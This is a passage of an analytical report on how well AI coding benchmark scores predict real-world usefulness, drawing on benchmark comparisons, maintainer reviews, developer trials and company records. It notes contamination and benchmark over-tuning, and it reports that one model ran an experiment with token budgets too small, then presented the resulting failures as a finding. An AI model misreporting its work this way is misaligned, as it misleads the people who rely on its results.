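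MiniMax M2.5, an open model, may be such a case. In February 2026 it ranked third on SWE-bench's own board, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the programmer Simon Willison. That board uses the same system prompt for every model. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports 39.6% for MiniMax M2.5 and 51.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on 48 recent SWE-rebench tasks, and 54.6% and 65.3% on the next month's 57 tasks. With five attempts per task, a gap of about 5 points would exceed rerun noise, and both gaps are more than twice that. However, SWE-rebench used a different harness from SWE-bench's board, and the two monthly sets may share some tasks.

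Another open model, GLM-5, trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 9.6 points in the first of these releases and by 2.5 in the second. Between the two releases, the team replaced a limit of 80 steps with a limit on context length, which may have helped models that work in many small steps. The small monthly samples could also produce a change of this size.

AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* draws a stronger conclusion from the spread of the scores. The six best models were 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified and nearly 6 points apart on SWE-rebench, and the article treats this difference as a sign of how some models got their scores. In AI-Radar's figures, the top six are 4.4 points apart. Six equally good models, each making five attempts at each of 57 tasks, would be spread over about 3.8 points by chance, so the wider spread is weak evidence of contamination.

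Some patterns from SWE-bench Verified also reappear on new issues. Google had reported that Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on that benchmark than the larger Gemini 3 Pro, and SWE-rebench's team found the same order on its newer issues, with scores of 57.6% and 56.5%.

### Public and private code in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro also allows a comparison between code that models may have seen and code they almost certainly haven't, though many tasks in its public set are faulty. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public set comes from projects with licences that discourage companies from using the code in proprietary products. The private set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases owned by startups. Both sets use the same task format.

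In the first results, GPT-5 fell from 23.1% on public code to 14.9% on private code, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. Given the number of tasks, GPT-5's fall is about three standard errors and Claude Opus 4.1's is less than two. But private projects may be harder, because a startup's code follows conventions that no public project shares. Separating the effect of prior exposure to the public code from the effect of difficulty would require a model known to have seen neither set.

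The falls in later results vary greatly between models:

| Model | Public set | Private set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | −10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9 | 23.4 | −22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7 | 9.1 | −33.6 |

The private scores come from copies of Scale's leaderboard on two other sites, Morph (2026) for Muse Spark 1.1 and Wombatech for the Claude models. Wombatech advises anyone choosing a model for a private codebase to use the private scores.

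That advice is sensible only if the columns have the same settings, and they may not. Scale Labs ran some models with at most 50 turns and a cap on cost, and others with 250 turns and no cap. GPT-5's public score has risen from about 23% at launch to 41.8% with no change in its training. If the private scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from the capped runs, the limits could account for most of their falls. Claude Opus 4.6 is also listed with a different harness from Claude Opus 4.5, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that the newer model generalises better.

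The 858 tasks whose results Scale does not publish would give a fairer comparison than the private set, because they differ from the public tasks more in exposure than in the kind of code.

### CAISI's public and unpublished tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, tests models on public benchmarks and on some that it keeps secret. Its secret programming benchmark, PortBench, asks an agent to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. These results combine CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

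| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0 | 78.0 | −3.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 89.6 | 80.1 | −9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79 | 60 | −19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1 | 60.7 | −26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.6 | 43.8 | −29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73 | 41 | −32 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75.3 | 41.7 | −33.6 |

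This comparison is better controlled than DeepSeek's table. CAISI ran the models itself, used the same harness and token budgets in the May evaluation, and chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. The two open models fall by 30 and 34 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model that starts from almost the same score, falls by 32. Weaker models may therefore lose more on PortBench whether or not their weights are public.

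The closed models also differ widely from one another. Claude Opus 4.8 is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points behind it on PortBench. This could be due to over-tuning or to a difference in skill, since rewriting a whole program is a different task from fixing a single bug.

A similar pattern appears on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public benchmark of security puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the puzzles, while GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 32%, though DeepSeek's score is an estimate from part of the tasks. A wide gap between models can therefore appear even when a benchmark is public.

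CAISI combines its benchmarks with a statistical model from educational testing. Model *i* has an ability *θ*ᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and the probability of success is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)).

The gap between two models in log-odds is then *θ*₁ − *θ*₂ on every task. This assumption of uniform difficulty fails between versions of Terminal-Bench, and it also fails here. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 0.42 log-odds on SWE-bench Verified and 1.51 on PortBench. A single ability score averages over such differences, so it depends on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, while the benchmarks DeepSeek selected suggested about two months.

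### Tasks from recorded terminal sessions

*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changed the source of the tasks, starting with 80,870 terminal recordings that people had shared on the site asciinema. The researchers filtered these, then used a language model to infer what each person was trying to do and a coding agent to rebuild the environment and write tests. They kept a task only if the recorded solution passed the tests and both an untouched container and deliberately incomplete solutions failed. This left 1,530 tasks, from which they selected and checked 200.

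Eight models attempted the 200 tasks using the Terminus 2 agent. Their scores had a correlation of 0.20 with their published Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. Chu and colleagues conclude that Terminal-Bench scores transfer weakly to real terminal work. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the relationship could still be fairly strong.

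GPT-5.5 scored 16 points higher than the open model Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but 4 points lower on the new tasks (53.5% against 57.5%). The 4-point deficit could be chance, but GPT-5.5 clearly did not keep its original lead. Part of that lead may have come from the harness, because the Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores are each model's official results, while the new scores all used Terminus 2.

Many of the new tasks depend on specialised tools. Of the 1,280 commands in the reference solutions, 91% never occur in Terminal-Bench. In one task that required a DjVu document, an agent spent 56 steps writing the binary data by hand and never tried the two installed programs that create such files. Chu and colleagues found that agents had not used a specialised tool from the reference solution in 55.3% of failed attempts. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate for successful attempts,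 in which agents also tended to use different commands from the person in the recording.

The tasks are also tidier than everyday work, because most of the recordings are planned demonstrations and the researchers excluded sessions that used a text editor. The recordings had been public for some time, so models may have seen them in training. A Claude model wrote the instructions, which may have favoured Claude Opus 4.7, the top scorer at 62.5%.

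### Whether open models lose more

If companies with open models tuned harder for public benchmarks, their models should do consistently worse on new tasks than closed models with the same scores on older benchmarks. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *TerminalWorld*, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 came second and third, and the four open models averaged 53.4% and the four closed ones 56.3%. Snorkel AI (2026) found no open model in the top eight on a newer benchmark of harder engineering tasks.

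Kimi K3's ranking varies widely between benchmarks. It fell far behind Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but it succeeded in 57 of 63 runs on a benchmark from the developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails, according to their August update (Ruby on Rails, 2026). That was level with Claude Fable 5 and one fewer than Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model was also second only to Claude Fable 5 on a fully private benchmark of office work. Its weakness on Terminal-Bench 3.0 therefore can't be a general inability to handle unseen tasks.

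Terminal-Bench's science edition, from August 2026, puts the leading closed models at a disadvantage because its makers selected tasks that were hard for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Terminal-Bench reports that those two models still had the highest scores, at 30.0% and 22.4%. The open models GLM-5.3 (8.1%) and Kimi K3 (7.1%) scored about the same as the closed models GPT-5.6 Terra (8.6%) and Grok 4.6 (7.1%). As on PortBench, the largest gap was between the strongest models and all the others. Open models were usually in the second group, so it is easy to mistake a difference in strength for a difference in tuning.

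By late November, an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists it at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%, a spread of about two tasks. DeepSeek's table listed the earlier Kimi K3 at 12.6%. The rise may reflect much greater ability, but the tasks had been public since August, so developers had time to train on similar ones. Testing that explanation would require a new set of tasks.

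## Expert review, trials and records of agents in real work

Benchmarks, even those made of new tasks, use a program to judge an agent's work. In most software projects a person decides whether to accept a change, and that person also considers whether colleagues will be able to read and maintain the code. Several groups have measured agents by standards like this, on work ranging from code that had already passed a benchmark's tests to the output of whole companies. Studies further from the benchmark measure something closer to what customers pay for, but they also change more things besides the model.

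### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passes the tests

Developers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request. Its maintainers then merge the change into the project or ask for corrections. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared such decisions with the results of automatic tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 of them from the JavaScript library stdlib. Human maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness passed the maintainers' tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged without changes.

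| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

All four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, though four is too few to estimate exact rates. Problems outside the main function were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed, so a pass was weak evidence of the quality of the rest of the work.

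Unclear requests were probably not the cause, since METR's researchers read every request and found them all clear. One asks for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. It names the function's three arguments and links to similar code. The difference was the standard for accepting code, which is strict in both projects because hundreds of people contribute to them. A programmer writing a script for personal use might have accepted the same code.

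The passing submissions were still useful. The researchers estimated that a person could make them mergeable in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. These are rough guesses by people who could see the finished human solution.

In a later, larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Nearly all the AI patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

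The models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. Part of this difference is noise in the reviewing, as the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had actually been merged. They often objected to details, since they rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. To correct for this noise, METR divided the models' merge rate by 0.68, which left a gap of 24.2 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7.

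That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With 47 patches, the 95% interval for the human merge rate is about 55% to 81%. The corrected gap would be roughly 18 points at the low end and 30 at the high end, which is large either way.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the reported problem. Better tests could have caught the last two problems; auditors found similarly weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-bench's tests were never meant to measure code quality, so two models can get similar test results but differ in how usable their work is. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but the maintainers judged the quality of GPT-5's code to be considerably worse.

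The agents also had only one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, a restriction human contributors rarely face. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers favoured the agents by ignoring missing tests. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and today's models may do much better.

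### Models on an organisation's own tasks

Much office work lacks the written problem report and known solution that come with SWE-bench issues. Epoch AI has tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that staff check each result against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee's work, and the score is the share of requirements met. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

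In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's work on one, analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2.

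The gap seems to show that models with equal benchmark scores can differ in ability, and perhaps in tuning. Results from the previous generation make that reading less certain. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and in October both met 65% of Epoch's requirements. A near-tie on the index therefore went with no gap in October and a 17-point gap the following month.

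Like CAISI's single ability score, the index averages over different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate scores by field. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Such differences could affect the result a lot because Epoch's tasks fell into only five categories in October, so a 40-point difference in one category would move the average by 8 points.

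The errors help explain why high benchmark scores don't carry over directly to real work. In one task GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. The experiment ran without crashing and produced numbers, so it could have passed a simple test. In another task Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than on work that depends on judgement.

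A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and somebody still has to find the errors. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is also partly a result of which tasks Epoch keeps, since removing solved tasks makes models look further from useful than they are. Staff removed a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

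The Remote Labor Index is a similar test that uses freelance projects from outside customers. People compare an agent's work with that of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. But Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were 0.3 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1, each in its maker's harness.

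The index has 240 projects, so those two models succeeded on about 38 and 15 of them, a difference too large to be chance. The result is good evidence that a terminal score is a poor guide to freelance work in general. But it is weak evidence that either company overtuned its model for the terminal, because many of the projects involve 3D models, video or architecture, and a model can be good at shell commands and bad at animation without any such tuning.

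### Trials with developers

In ordinary use, agents rarely work alone. A developer explains the job, corrects the agent and finishes what it leaves undone. Controlled trials measure how the developer and agent perform together, usually by how long they take to complete a task.

The best-known trial came from METR in 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for, mostly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

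Models of that period could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified, but the trial differed from the benchmark in almost every respect. The developers knew their projects' unwritten rules and could do most tasks quickly themselves. Timing also continued until the work met the project's standards, including those for tests and documentation.

*Research Update* used 18 tasks from the same projects as the trial, so its estimates help show whether repairs could account for the trial's slowdown. Repairing one of the agent's submissions would have taken an estimated 42 minutes on average, including those that failed the tests, while a person needed 78 minutes for the whole task. The agent would therefore have saved time only if writing the instructions, waiting and reading the result took less than 36 minutes. This suggests that the need for repairs only partly explains the slowdown.

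METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are consistent with no effect.

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some didn't join the study, and others withheld tasks because any task they submitted might be assigned to the group without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the others, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining six is 8%. The second trial also paid less than the first,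 which may have changed who took part.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's warning that the data are "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". The 19% slowdown therefore no longer describes current tools. The trial also found that developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by almost 40 percentage points. This finding is probably still relevant because it concerns people more than models. It is a reason for caution about surveys such as METR's poll of 349 technical workers, who estimated their own gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times.

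A newer trial design lets every participant use AI. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each of them eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

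This is the most direct evidence that a newer model keeps its advantage when people work with it. But it comes from a pilot with a single task, and success was measured by running time, which is as easy to check automatically as a benchmark result. The pilot also doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. Researchers could use the same design to test whether benchmark gains carry over, by assigning people to two models with a known difference in scores and checking whether the difference in their work is of similar size.

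### Records of output from companies

Company records cover far more work than any trial, over months or years, but developers aren't assigned to use AI at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The developers had unlimited use of Cursor and later Claude Code.

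| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times, but other things at the company changed during those months. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use it with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more. The estimate of that later gain is less certain, because more productive developers may use AI more.

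Two stricter methods gave smaller gains from adoption, 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. SWE-bench's projects are mostly old and large, so they resemble the company projects where AI helped least.

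Goodhart's law applies to pull request counts as it does to benchmark scores. Developers probably did not double the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because pull requests became larger and the number of new features more than doubled. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure misses many defects and all gradual damage to the code.

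Each reviewer at the company handled about twice as many pull requests, and AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. Reviewers increasingly approved changes without a comment. This makes acceptance hard to use as a measure of quality. The same patch may be more likely to be merged in 2026 than in 2024 because fewer people read it closely. Review work has also grown outside the company. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

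More code also does not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If these figures are taken at face value, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before at the largest increase. Some of the extra activity may have gone into larger releases, and some into code that never reached users.

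Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The estimate is much smaller than eight because research also depends on work other than coding. In a standard economic model, research output is proportional to (code)^*a* × (other work)^(1−*a*), so eight times the code with the other work unchanged gives 8^*a* times the output, which is 2 for *a* = 1/3 and 2.8 for *a* = 1/2.

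The company's records don't show which model a developer was using, so they can't be used to test whether a model's benchmark rank predicts how often users accept its work. The researchers could only check whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They found no significant change after any of them, although reviewers at the time regarded the last two as large advances. Few non-users remained for comparison by then, only 36 after the final release, so the researchers could have missed a real benefit.

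Session logs are more detailed. METR has analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff to see whether transcripts can put an upper limit on the time agents save. But to test benchmark rankings fairly against such logs, a company would also have to assign models at random, because developers tend to give their hardest jobs to the model they trust most. This can push the best model's acceptance rate below that of a weaker model.

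### When a gap is evidence of tuning

A gap between test results and usefulness exists even where tuning is impossible. The human-written patches in the maintainer study had all passed the benchmark's tests, and the people who wrote them had not been trained on SWE-bench, yet the maintainers rejected 32% of the patches. Tests check what code does, so working code that lacks the expected documentation or style will pass them and still disappoint a reviewer. This is a construct validity problem, and it would remain even if no model had been trained with a benchmark in mind.

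Training could still widen the gap without targeting a particular benchmark. Reinforcement learning rewards results that a program can check, so models may improve faster at all work of that kind than at other work, as METR suggested in 2025. A model trained this way would pass new and private tests as easily as old ones but still write code that maintainers reject.

A gap that grows over time is a possible sign of tuning, but the maintainer study gives no sign that newer models' passing patches were worth less than older ones'. The gap grew by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), but it would grow with the pass rate even if maintainers always accepted the same share of passing patches. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues and the newest on 63. With a constant acceptance rate of about 55%, after the correction for noise, the gap would have risen from 14 to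 30 points, or about 12 points a year. The observed growth was no faster than that. METR also found that the trend was not robust. Among models that led the field at their release, the gap grew by only 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

Better evidence would come from comparing a base model with a copy fine-tuned for the benchmark. Both would attempt the same tasks in the same harness, and maintainers would review the patches without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the base model passes the tests on 40% of tasks and maintainers accept half of those patches, or 20% of all attempts. Fine-tuning raises the pass rate to 60%. If the new passes are as good as the old ones, the accepted share should rise to about 30%. If it rises only to 22%, most of the gain consists of patches that pass the tests but that maintainers reject. Training a second copy for as long on unrelated programming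 tasks would help show whether the effect comes from the benchmark training or from any training with automatic rewards.

Such an experiment would need about 180 tasks to distinguish 22% from 30%, almost twice as many as METR's maintainer study had. This estimate uses the earlier formula for the smallest detectable difference and assumes that the maintainers' verdict differs between the two models on 15% of tasks.
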